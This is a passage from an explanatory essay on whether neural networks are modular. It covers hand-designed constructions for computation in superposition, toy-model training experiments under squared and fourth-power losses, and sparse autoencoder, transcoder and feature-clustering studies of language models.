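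Without the ReLU, every neuron would pass on its noise, each layer would multiply the squared error by Td/D, and the noise would soon exceed the signal. But a neuron that belongs only to inactive circuits should receive an input of zero or less. As long as the noise is too small to push this input above zero, the ReLU outputs exactly 0, so only the neurons of active circuits pass on noise.

### The limit on the number of circuits

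For the average error to stay below the signal, zTd²/D² has to be small, so T must be well below D²/(zd²). A stricter condition is that every circuit works on every allowed input. There are roughly Tᶻ ways to choose the active circuits. If the errors behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest squared error among Tᶻ draws is about 2z ln T times the average. This adds a factor of z and a logarithm, and the limit becomes

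T ≈ D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors

D² is the number of weights in a layer of the large network, and d² is the number in a layer of one circuit. With z = 1, the formula therefore implies that the circuits can't have more weights in total than the network that contains them. Adler and Shavit's counting argument leads to much the same conclusion.

For 1,000 neurons and circuits of width 4, the formulas give these numbers when constants and logarithms are left out:

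| Arrangement | Number of circuits |
|---|---|
| Each circuit has its own neurons | 250 |
| Shared neurons, 1 circuit active | 62,500 |
| Shared neurons, 2 active | 15,625 |
| Shared neurons, 5 active | 2,500 |
| Shared neurons, 16 active | 244 |
| Storing the circuits' activations without computing, 1 active | about 9 trillion |

Sharing stops being worthwhile when z reaches the square root of D/d, which is about 16 here. The figure of 62,500 also omits large factors. Including the factor of 2 ln T reduces it to about 3,800, and letting the error accumulate over five layers reduces it further to about 900, with the largest errors still as big as the signal.

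### A test with rotations

The designers tested the construction by writing the weights of such a network by hand. Each circuit received a two-dimensional vector and rotated it by a fixed angle in every layer, only when its on/off signal was 1. Two of the circuit's four neurons held the vector, and the other two held the signal.

They had first tried rotations without a signal. This failed to meet the requirements because a rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged, so it passes on a small error in full. An inactive circuit has to block small errors. The on/off signal, α, therefore goes through a step function in each layer:

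α → ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This returns 0 for any α below 0.25 and 1 for any α above 0.75, so it removes moderate noise in both states.

With 557 circuits in 1,000 neurons and one circuit active, the average circuit did better than guessing for the first four of five rotations, but the first two were the only rotations in which all 557 did. With two circuits active, the first rotation was the only one in which they all did, and with three active, at least one circuit failed immediately. The designers concluded that about 500 circuits were already hard to fit. They thought error correction might let the circuits run for more layers, but doubted it would make room for many more circuits.

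The step function helps explain why overlap with a second active circuit matters so much. An inactive circuit that shares a neuron with one active circuit reads an on/off signal of about 1/6, which is below the threshold of 0.25. If it shares neurons with two active circuits, it reads about 1/3 and partly turns on. In a network of this size, roughly ten circuits would overlap with two active ones in this way. Their activity turns on more neurons, which let through more noise and turn on further circuits. The designers compared this runaway growth to a seizure. Their error formulas were mostly accurate while the noise was small, but underestimated it once the growth began.

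One of them later estimated that the construction works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. For D = 1,000 and d = 4, this allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if each had its own neurons. Sharing would become worthwhile only in wider networks. If the same threshold applied at D = 10,000, the network could hold 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 without sharing.

The premise that circuits sharing neurons form one interacting mass is therefore not always true, but it describes an overfilled network well. Whether it holds depends on how many circuits the network has, how wide they are and how many are active at once.

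### What the circuits have to be like

Besides sparse activity and resistance to noise when inactive, the construction needs circuits that don't amplify noise when active. The original calculation also assumed that the weights of different circuits were uncorrelated. If the weights are alike, the errors from many circuits add up instead of partly cancelling. The rotation circuits violated this assumption because they all handled the on/off signal in the same way. The revised construction separates the circuits' average weights from each circuit's deviation from that average. It embeds the average weights through a separate matrix with some negative entries, chosen so that the interference between circuits averages out to zero.

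Another simplification, which may matter more for real networks, is that the input determines which circuits are active, and they stay active to the end without exchanging information. In a language model, an early circuit's output probably affects which later circuits run. The designers expected this in real networks, but their error analysis does not cover it.

The construction suggests that each circuit in a trained network should use only a small share of the neurons. A neuron that carries a circuit's signal also lets through noise, so a circuit spread over every neuron would collect noise from all of them. The designers thought this would hold for almost any way of computing in superposition over several layers, though they acknowledged that other operations in a transformer might reduce noise differently. Early evidence from small trained networks is mixed. *Compressed Computation under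 L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that each feature used its own small set of neurons, while *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits and notes that the published constructions generally rely on sparse weights.

This prediction is about connections rather than activity. In the rotation network, most neurons should be at zero on any one input, whereas about 20 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2's non-attention layers are active at a time. This difference is not evidence against computation in superposition, because a pair of neurons can block noise even when both are active. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0 and also above 1, where both neurons are active.

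### An exact construction for one active circuit

If only one circuit is active at a time, circuits can share neurons without causing any error. *Ping pong computation in superposition* shows how to fit D²/d² circuits this way, which matches the formula above with z = 1 and the logarithms dropped.

The construction divides the D neurons into D/d blocks of d neurons and gives each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, (i, j). It runs a circuit in these steps:

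1. Load the circuit's input into block i, along with labels that identify i and j.
2. Use the label for j to apply a large negative bias to every block except j in the next layer, so that all the others output 0.
3. Apply the circuit's first weight matrix, which connects block i to block j. The label for i supplies the circuit's own bias.
4. Swap the two blocks and apply the circuit's next weight matrix, from j back to i. Repeat until the circuit is finished, then unload the result.

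With D = 1,000 and d = 4, there are 250 blocks and therefore 62,500 ordered pairs. The labels need another 258 neurons, 250 for the label that uses one neuron per block and 8 for the label that can use a binary code. The network also needs two more layers than the circuits, for loading and unloading. The author tested a similar version with 16,384 random circuits of width 8 and D = 1,024, but only for one-layer circuits.

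Every weight between the blocks belongs to exactly one circuit, so one could change or delete a circuit's weights without affecting any other circuit. But each neuron belongs to hundreds of circuits, and removing a single block from one layer would damage 250 circuits.

The method doesn't extend directly to two circuits active at once. If circuits (i, j) and (k, l) ran at the same time, blocks j and l would both have to be open. The signal in block i would then also reach block l, through the weights of circuit (i, l), which should be inactive.

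A commenter raised a deeper objection to counting circuits in this setting. The input has to identify the active circuit, and the rules don't limit how much information it can use to do so. The input could therefore describe the circuit's weights, and a general-purpose emulator inside the network could run the circuit from that description. The number of circuits would then not depend on the network's size, because their weights would be stored outside it. The author accepted this as a good argument against the setup and suggested considering only circuits that are very deep relative to the network's width, but called this a "hacky fix". The construction itself doesn't use the loophole, since its labels only specify two blocks, so it still shows that circuits can share neurons without any interference.

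### Which kinds of modularity these networks have

All these networks have sparse use because their designers assumed it. They also have separability if one removes the right parts. Deleting one circuit's term from the sum that defines W removes that circuit and slightly reduces the noise in the others.

In the rotation network, even removing neurons would separate the circuits fairly well. Removing a circuit's 24 neurons from one layer destroys that circuit, but removes at most one of the six copies of each neuron in any other circuit. At worst, the other circuit's on/off signal falls from 1 to 0.83, the step function restores it to 1, and the circuit's vector becomes a sixth shorter. Any two circuits would therefore show a double dissociation, although no circuit has neurons of its own and the layer can't be divided into 557 sets.

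How modular the network is depends on which parts are being grouped. The circuits overlap too much for the neurons of the large network to form clusters. But if the parts are the neurons of the original small circuits, each circuit is a cluster that interacts with the others only through noise. If we ignore the noise, a graph of these parts would have a modularity Q of 1 − 1/557, or 0.998, close to the maximum of 1.

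This grouping was present from the start because the designers began with separate circuits. The constructions don't explain why mechanisms would form larger modules, such as one for a system's goals and another for its model of the world. Each of these modules could be treated as a single wide circuit, but modules that run on every input break the assumption of sparse use. If all T circuits are active, z equals T, and the condition for a small average error, zTd²/D² < 1, becomes T < D/d, which is the number of circuits that fit with separate neurons. By this calculation, sharing neurons lets a network fit many more circuits when it has thousands of rarely used mechanisms, but not when it has a few large modules that are always in use.

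## Whether trained networks compute in superposition

People chose the weights in all these constructions, and gradient descent may never find such weights. To test whether it does, researchers have trained small networks on tasks that require more computations than the networks have neurons.

### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a toy model that Braun and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. The model has 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. For every input x, it has to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons and adds them to the output, so the model's 50 neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs.

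Without superposition, the network could give one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. Ignoring an active input x adds no loss when x is negative and a loss of x² when x is positive, which averages 1/6. This naive solution ignores half the inputs, so its average loss per active input is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06, according to the forum version of the study, and it treated all 100 inputs alike. It seemed to be computing all 100 functions in superposition.

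Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the residual connection. The model first places its inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and later reads them back by measuring the overlap with each direction. The directions are not quite perpendicular, so the residual connection returns each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. The neurons have to correct this. Bhagat and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to training the neurons alone on

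y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes other inputs into each target.

The correction makes a lower loss possible. Suppose one input is active, and the network outputs zero whenever that input is negative. For positive inputs the target is (I + M)x, where I is the identity matrix, and 50 neurons can reproduce only 50 of its 100 dimensions. If M is zero, every dimension matters equally and half the error remains. If M is not zero, some dimensions matter more than others, and the network can reproduce the 50 that matter most. The resulting reduction in error is proportional to σ, the typical size of M's entries, while the error from the mixing that the network fails to reproduce is proportional to σ². By this rough calculation, the loss for a random symmetric M should be lowest, at roughly 0.063, when σ is about 0.028.

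Bhagat and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The loss fell as σ increased to about 0.03, then rose as σ increased further. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 dimensions that I + M stretches most. With M set to zero, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs.

Braun and colleagues had suspected that the mixing merely helped training find a good solution. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with mixing and then continuing without it. The loss immediately returned to the naive level, which rules out that explanation. However, they could not fully explain the trained weights. Weights they built by hand from M beat the naive solution but not the trained network.

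### Why squared error does not reward superposition

Without the mixing matrix, superposition ought to help with the task, but training still finds the naive solution. The loss function seems to be the cause. Linda Linsefors and Phil (2026), in *MSE loss does not generate superposition*, studied the simplest case, in which a network stores T features in D neurons, one feature is active at a time, and a linear readout has to recover it. They compared dropping some features, merging several into one neuron, and spreading them all along different directions. The table gives the results for four features in two neurons.

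| Arrangement | Readings when one feature is active | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep two features, drop two | 1 for a kept feature, 0 for a dropped one | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |
| Merge the features in pairs | 0.5 for the feature and 0.5 for its partner | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Spread them at 45-degree intervals | 0.5 for the feature, 0.35 and −0.35 for two others | 0.5 | 0.09 |

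Squared error is the same for all three. Linsefors and Phil found the value 1 − D/T in each case they solved exactly, and suspected that it holds for every arrangement that uses all the neurons. It does, because storing the features and reading them back with the best linear readout projects T dimensions onto a D-dimensional subspace. The projection loses T − D dimensions whichever subspace it is, so the average error per feature is 1 − D/T.

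Whether two circuits write their results to the same direction matters a great deal for modularity. If they do, the network has in effect merged them, because no later layer can distinguish which one was active. A later layer can still separate them if they write to different directions. Squared error does not favour either outcome, so a small additional pressure can determine which one occurs.

This is consistent with the superposition that Elhage and colleagues found with squared error. Their model applied a ReLU after the readout, which removes enough interference to make spreading features out worthwhile. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct next token. When Linsefors and Phil trained tiny networks with one active feature, cross-entropy produced clear superposition, while squared error produced no consistent pattern. The failure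 under squared error is therefore weak evidence about language models.

### Superposition under a fourth-power loss

Bushnaq had suggested in a comment on the forum version that a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily might work. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, so that mixing could not help, and trained the network to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, with two inputs active at a time on average. The only other important change was to average the fourth power of the error instead of its square.

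With squared error, the network learned half the functions and did not learn the rest. With the error raised to the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the loss across functions, divided by its mean, measures this difference. This ratio is 1 if half the functions have zero loss and the other half all have the same positive loss. It was 0.999 for squared error and about 0.03 for the fourth power. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave results similar to the fourth power.

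The trained network gives each input a code, a set of five to seven neurons that the input activates, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. The network computes each input's output by combining the activations of roughly the same neurons. The researchers checked this by moving one input's activations onto another input's neurons. Whenever the two codes had the same number of neurons, the network gave its strongest output for the second input. The network also shrinks its outputs to about 81 per cent of the correct value, which reduces the signal that leaks into the outputs of inactive inputs.

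This is good evidence that gradient descent can find computation in superposition. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times as high, though much of that gap comes from the loss function, which heavily penalizes ignored inputs. A larger network with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons also spread its error evenly, but the researchers did not check how it worked. They cite concurrent work by Gibson (2026), who found similar codes in a network that had to report which inputs were active.

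The choice of neurons for each code seems to be largely arbitrary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned codes with randomly generated ones, adjusted to overlap as little as possible, and fitted three numbers to set the weights. The best version had a loss only 1.12 times that of the trained network. If training assigns codes this freely in larger networks, we can't tell whether two functions are related from whether their codes share a neuron.

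### Noise and the number of neurons per circuit

The multi-layer construction implied that each circuit should use only a few neurons, to limit noise. But most of the trained examples have only one computing layer, so they lack the main source of that noise. *Circuits in Superposition 2* points out that such networks don't need to learn to suppress it.

Linsefors tried to imitate the middle of a deep network by adding noise to the inputs. The network had to represent more small circuits than it had hidden neurons, with one or a few active at a time. Noise made it use far fewer neurons per circuit, as Linsefors had predicted. Linsefors had also expected each circuit to stay somewhat spread across neurons so that the circuits remained distinguishable, but the network used close to the minimum number of neurons and seemed to have no tendency to maintain superposition.

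This was a preliminary observation, reported without measurements, and the network was trained on squared error. Squared error is the same whether circuits are merged or spread out, so even mild noise could be enough to make the network merge them. The observation supports the prediction that noise makes circuits sparse over neurons, but it does not show how many circuits a network would keep distinct under a loss that rewards keeping them apart.

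Without noise, training can produce dense circuits rather than sparse ones. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network, usually with 1,000 neurons, to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. Every neuron had substantial weights from every input, and each weight took one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25.

For any two inputs, there are then four kinds of neuron. The next table shows their outputs with a bias of 0.05, leaving out the effect of other inputs.

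| Inputs on | A: both weights positive | B₁: only the first positive | B₂: only the second positive | C: both negative | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. The readout averages over all the neurons of each kind, which reduces the noise from other inputs. Newgas estimates that, when few inputs are on, the error variance falls as 1/d, where d is the number of neurons. In the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, it falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√d. Weight decay also favours spreading a computation over many small weights. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair of inputs, the network kept the dense solution.

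The experiment gives only limited evidence about learned circuits, because much of the network's performance comes from its large readout, which has its own weights for every pair. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout looked similar and the error was higher only by a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues had already proved that wide random layers allow such readouts.

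In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a forum version of the study, Newgas argues that a network trained on two AND problems with no inputs in common might still learn one large circuit for both, because each would benefit from averaging over all the neurons. Nobody seems to have trained such a network, which would directly test whether separable tasks produce separate parts. Adding noise would make the test more informative, because noise should put dense circuits at a disadvantage.

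### Sharing neurons without needing to

Small networks also share neurons when they have more than they need. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, and the output had to be 1 if both inputs in any pair were on. Eight neurons, one for each pair, would have been enough.

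The network instead gave each pair a code of several neurons, and the codes overlapped. For example, one pair had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and another to neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. These neurons pushed the output towards 1. Other neurons pushed it away from 1 and responded when only one input of a pair was on.

Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are so many more of them than non-overlapping ones. This hypothesis resembles Lecomte and colleagues' finding that neurons can become polysemantic by accident.

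Adler and colleagues compared the weights leaving each input, ignoring their signs, and matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar. Given enough training data, this almost always recovered every pair despite the overlap. Functions that share neurons can therefore remain distinct in the weights, at least in very small networks.

In a further test, Adler and colleagues gave networks with 32 inputs a growing list of conditions, each requiring four inputs to be on. With 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, errors began to appear when the number of conditions reached the number of neurons. The theoretical limit grows almost as the square of the number of neurons, so training in this experiment fell far short of the capacity that the constructions suggest. The result may depend on the details of the task, since half the examples were near misses with three of the four inputs on.

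Other trained networks compute only partly in superposition. *Computation in superposition* describes a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. The network partly used the paper's hand-designed overlapping code, but some of its neurons used a strategy that did not involve superposition.

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) studied small transformers that learned to add and multiply numbers modulo 97, with shared layers and a separate readout for each task. The readouts were nearly perpendicular, which Xu interprets as separation between the tasks. But each readout has more than 12,000 weights, and two random lists of that length are nearly perpendicular too. Scaling all the weights up or down by 5 per cent destroyed performance. Xu describes the solutions as superposed in the weights, but neither the angle between the readouts nor the sensitivity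 to scaling shows whether adding and multiplying use separate circuits.

### How many independent circuits real models contain

These experiments support part of the argument against modularity. Training can make unrelated functions share neurons, sometimes for no good reason. The evidence that trained networks compute more functions than they have neurons comes from one-layer networks on very simple tasks, and the result depends on the loss function. It is uncertain whether language models do the same over many layers.

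Bushnaq has reported an early impression from splitting the weights of GPT-2 small into rank-one matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. He found that a layer rarely had more of these matrices than neurons. A layer has 3,072 neurons outside its attention heads, and the square of that number is about 9.4 million, so the model would be far below the theoretical limit. He expected wider models to have more circuits relative to their neurons, but doubted that any real model comes close to one circuit per weight.

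This is an informal remark about one small model, and a method that fails to split some pieces would also give a low count. A low count also would not mean that each piece has its own neuron, since Adler and colleagues found overlapping codes even with only half as many functions as neurons. GPT-2 small passes information between layers in 768 dimensions, so a layer with 3,000 pieces would have to read from overlapping directions.

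If the count is right, though, superposition is a weaker threat to modularity. Independent circuits have no pieces in common, so there cannot be more circuits than pieces. Interference between circuits that share neurons grows with the number of circuits, so it should be easier to limit when there are no more circuits than neurons. It would also take less pressure to move the circuits onto separate neurons, because the network could separate them without giving up many functions.

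If the count is low, it is unclear how a model can store so many facts. Bushnaq and the other designers of the rotation network speculated that a model may not need an independent lookup for each fact. For example, the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France are both Paris, so a model could have one general mechanism for text that continues with "Paris", which many prompts could activate. They also suggested that circuits for memorised facts may be shallow, so errors would have fewer layers in which to build up.

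Facts that share an answer still take up capacity, because the mechanism has to recognise every prompt that calls for "Paris". Adler and colleagues trained networks on a similar task, in which many conditions lead to a single output, and the networks began to fail at about one condition per neuron. Real facts may be easier to store if their prompts have more in common than those randomly chosen conditions.

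Shared mechanisms would explain why jobs overlap in a network without superposition, but they pose a different problem for modularity. Suppose that removing some neurons harms a model's knowledge of both landmarks and capitals. If two independent lookups share these neurons, it should be possible to harm one kind of knowledge and spare the other by removing different parts, such as directions or pieces of the weights. If both kinds of knowledge depend on the same lookup, removing it will harm both, however the network is divided into parts.

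Some sharing is compatible with modules. A lookup that many jobs use can be a module if it does one thing and has few connections to the rest of the network. In the experiments by Csordás and colleagues, a network that learned addition twice would have been better designed with one shared adder. Sharing becomes a problem for modularity when most mechanisms serve several jobs. If two jobs use ten mechanisms each and have one in common, they form two groups with a link between them. If they have eight in common, they form a single group, and each job has only two mechanisms of its own. Engineers who wanted to freeze a system's goals and retrain everything else would then have to freeze many of the mechanisms that other jobs use, even if superposition caused no interference.

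## Looking for modules among features

Counting the mechanisms that two jobs share requires a list of the mechanisms. The usual approach is to list the network's features with a method that allows more features than dimensions. The local interaction basis did not allow this, because it never gave a layer more new axes than the layer had neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero on any one input. Its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

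fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, eᵢ is the direction along which the encoder reads it, and dᵢ is the direction along which the decoder writes it. The constants bᵢ and c are biases. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. Multiplying by the length of dᵢ prevents the autoencoder from lowering this penalty just by making fᵢ small and dᵢ long.

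An autoencoder can separate the five features of the toy model's pentagon much as the toy model does. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU give 0.69 for that feature and 0 for the other four. A decoder vector of length 1.45 then restores the original activations.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65 per cent of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, but even among the rest, fewer than one in 30,000 was active on an average token. The penalty forces features to be rarely active, so we can learn little about Claude from this number alone. It is more informative that so few features could account for at least 65 per cent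 of the variance in the activations.

### From a list of features to a graph

A list of features can provide evidence of sparse use, but not of grouping or separability, which depend on how the features interact. A transcoder makes these interactions easier to trace. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads a layer's input and learns to produce the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. Researchers mostly use transcoders for a transformer's MLPs, the layers of neurons between its attention layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which all later layers read. If feature i belongs to one transcoder and feature j to a later one, the direct link between them is therefore

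Vⱼᵢ = eⱼ·dᵢ

The virtual weight between features i and j is the overlap between the direction that feature i writes to and the direction that feature j reads from. Researchers call it virtual because the network does not store it as a separate number. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* reports that inserting sparse autoencoders and transcoders into GPT-2 small makes the links between features strictly linear, so researchers can calculate effects without approximating. One could then, in principle, look for clusters in the graph of all virtual weights.

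### Links that do no useful work

Modules are hard to find among features in superposition because these features are rarely perpendicular, so almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the term "interference weights" for virtual weights that result from superposition and do not help the network.

The basic toy model of superposition can be seen as running one tiny circuit per feature, rather than storing features. Each circuit copies its feature from input to output. The weights between input and output features are then U = WᵀW. With enough dimensions, each feature would connect only to itself. In the pentagon, where five features share two dimensions, each feature also connects to two others with weight 0.31 and to the remaining two with weight −0.81. The five separate circuits therefore look like one fully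 connected graph, although the ReLU and the bias can block everything that passes along these extra links when only one feature is present.

Olah and colleagues trained networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present 2 per cent of the time. To find the useful weights, they removed each weight and measured the change in the loss. They also compared two networks that started from different random weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

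In a real one-layer language model that Olah and colleagues had studied earlier, useful weights overlapped in size with the others, so they could not be separated out by ignoring small weights. To reproduce this overlap, the team designed a circuit with 128 features in eight blocks of 16. The circuit had only a tenth of the possible connections inside each block and none between blocks. They trained a network with only 16 dimensions to imitate it.

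The blocks were chosen for technical reasons, but they are also modules by construction, so the example shows how interference weights affect a modularity score. The circuit has about 205 useful weights among 16,384 pairs of features. If these weights are equal in size and spread evenly over the blocks, dividing the features by block gives a modularity of Q = 0.875. Suppose superposition then adds an interference weight a tenth as large to each remaining pair. Together, the interference weights total about eight times the useful ones. Only 21 per cent of the total weight now lies inside the blocks, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance, so Q falls to 0.09 even though the useful circuits are as separate as before.

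Interference weights can also be largest between unrelated jobs. In another test, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features, and the two sets were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. This fits the earlier finding that features which rarely coincide can overlap with little harm. A graph of raw weights may therefore connect two jobs most strongly when the network does them at different times.

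Whether to delete these links depends on the purpose. They are part of the network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network err. Olah and colleagues thought alignment researchers could probably ignore the links, but said this needed serious scrutiny.

### Interference weights in a language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such links in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

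For example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" pushes the model towards "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model mostly counteract this weight, so its harmful effect is small.

The researchers scored each weight on its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. A weight's size was a poor guide to its helpfulness, though it worked well for some features, such as one for Chinese text. Effectiveness was a better guide. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the most effective of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample.

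Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07 but still left 50 million weights, many more than the original model had. In a random sample, 48 per cent of the weights were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.4 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent.

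Interference therefore explains only part of this graph's density. A dense graph can still have clusters, and Turner and colleagues did not look for any. They suspect that the same model would look much sparser if it were described using different parts, for example after grouping its tokens by language or part of speech. They also acknowledge that some of their transcoder's features were polysemantic.

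### One input or the whole model

Anthropic's researchers had earlier avoided interference weights by studying one input at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. They then drew an attribution graph showing how the active features led to the model's output on a particular prompt. Feature i's direct contribution to feature j is its activity times the virtual weight, fᵢVⱼᵢ. An inactive feature contributes nothing, so most interference weights disappear from the graph.

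These graphs are still hard to read because they can contain hundreds of densely connected features, which people usually sort into groups by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the sorting. These groups help explain one answer, but they need not be modules, because modularity concerns how the parts interact over everything the network does. Two groups may be unconnected on a prompt about chemistry but work closely together on a prompt about law.

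A compromise is to average contributions over many inputs. Anthropic's team found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger language model, went unused over millions of tokens because the features they link were never active together. Weighting each link by how often its features are active together removes these cases, but not interference between features that often coincide, such as two that both occur in legal text. The graph could therefore show clusters by topic even if the links inside them did nothing useful.

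Limited computing power is a further obstacle for larger models. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible pairs, so testing how each link affects the loss is impractical. Olah and colleagues tried measures that need less computation, such as a link's average contribution, and found them promising in the toy model. Turner and colleagues say their measures do not scale well to the largest models.

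### Clusters of features that occur together

Most searches for groups of features have looked at which features are active together, without using virtual weights. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this for about 16,000 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block.

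The researchers tried several measures of how strongly two features were associated, and the phi coefficient worked best. It is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always appear in the same blocks. For example, if two features each appear in 10 of 100 blocks and share 5, their phi coefficient is 0.44. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to divide the features into a chosen number of groups, which they called lobes, after the lobes of the brain.

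With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Features in the same lobe also tended to have similar directions. The agreement between lobes and directions was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels. In a second test, a simple classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how closely the lobes and directions match.

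The lobes group features by topic. Code contains many tokens that prose does not, so clustering the words of the documents would probably separate code from prose too. The match with directions is some evidence about the model, but features can share a direction without interacting. The features for code might all feed into the same mechanisms as the features for prose. Li and colleagues did not test separability either, since they did not remove a lobe to see what the model could no longer do.

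### Clusters that change what a model does

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups that run through several layers of the same model, and then intervened on them. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run a prompt, such as a question about the capital of China, and keep the five most active features in each layer at each token.
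2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activity over the tokens of the prompt has a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop any feature that is active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text.
4. Treat each connected set of the remaining features as a group.

The experiments used three kinds of question: facts about countries, translations of words, and verb forms, such as the past tense. For each kind, they selected groups of features that seemed to represent a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city". Switching off the China group made the model answer with the capitals of other countries. Switching it off and amplifying the Nigeria group made the model give the matching fact about Nigeria.

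On country facts, such swaps succeeded in 96 per cent of cases for concepts and 93 per cent for relations. Swapping both at once, so that a question about China's capital should get the answer to one about Nigeria's currency, succeeded in 90 per cent. The success rates for concepts, relations and both together were 75, 98 and 64 per cent for translation, but only 48, 23 and 19 per cent for verbs. Attempts to switch the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense almost always failed.

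Deng and colleagues also tested whether removing groups harmed other answers. The model had originally answered every question correctly. The table's figures for a task's own questions exclude those about the removed concept and relation.

| Groups removed | Accuracy on country facts | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
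| verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The groups for countries and translations, but not those for verbs, were thus largely separable from the rest. This is the best evidence here for separability in a language model, but it comes from a few dozen simple concepts and relations, and the researchers chose the groups partly by hand, based on their effects.

The country groups represent topics, while a group for "capital city" comes closer to having a function, since it can be combined with different countries. The evidence that each group is a module whose features interact densely is weaker, because the links in these graphs are correlations, not measured effects. If two features in neighbouring layers are each active only on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whether or not either affects the other.

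The residual stream makes such matches likely. If an early layer writes "China" to the stream and later layers leave it there, an autoencoder at each layer will find nearly the same feature. A group that spans many layers may therefore be one stored fact found repeatedly rather than many interacting parts. Two results fit this reading. Eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, and some spanned nearly every layer. When the researchers repeated the translation experiment with transcoders, which describe what a layer computes rather than what the stream contains, only about 27 per cent of swaps succeeded.

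The third step also removes features that could connect the groups. Deng and colleagues report that switching off the more frequently active features made the model's output incoherent. A network could have many removable groups for particular topics and still depend on a shared set of features that does not divide into modules.

### Whether features are the right parts

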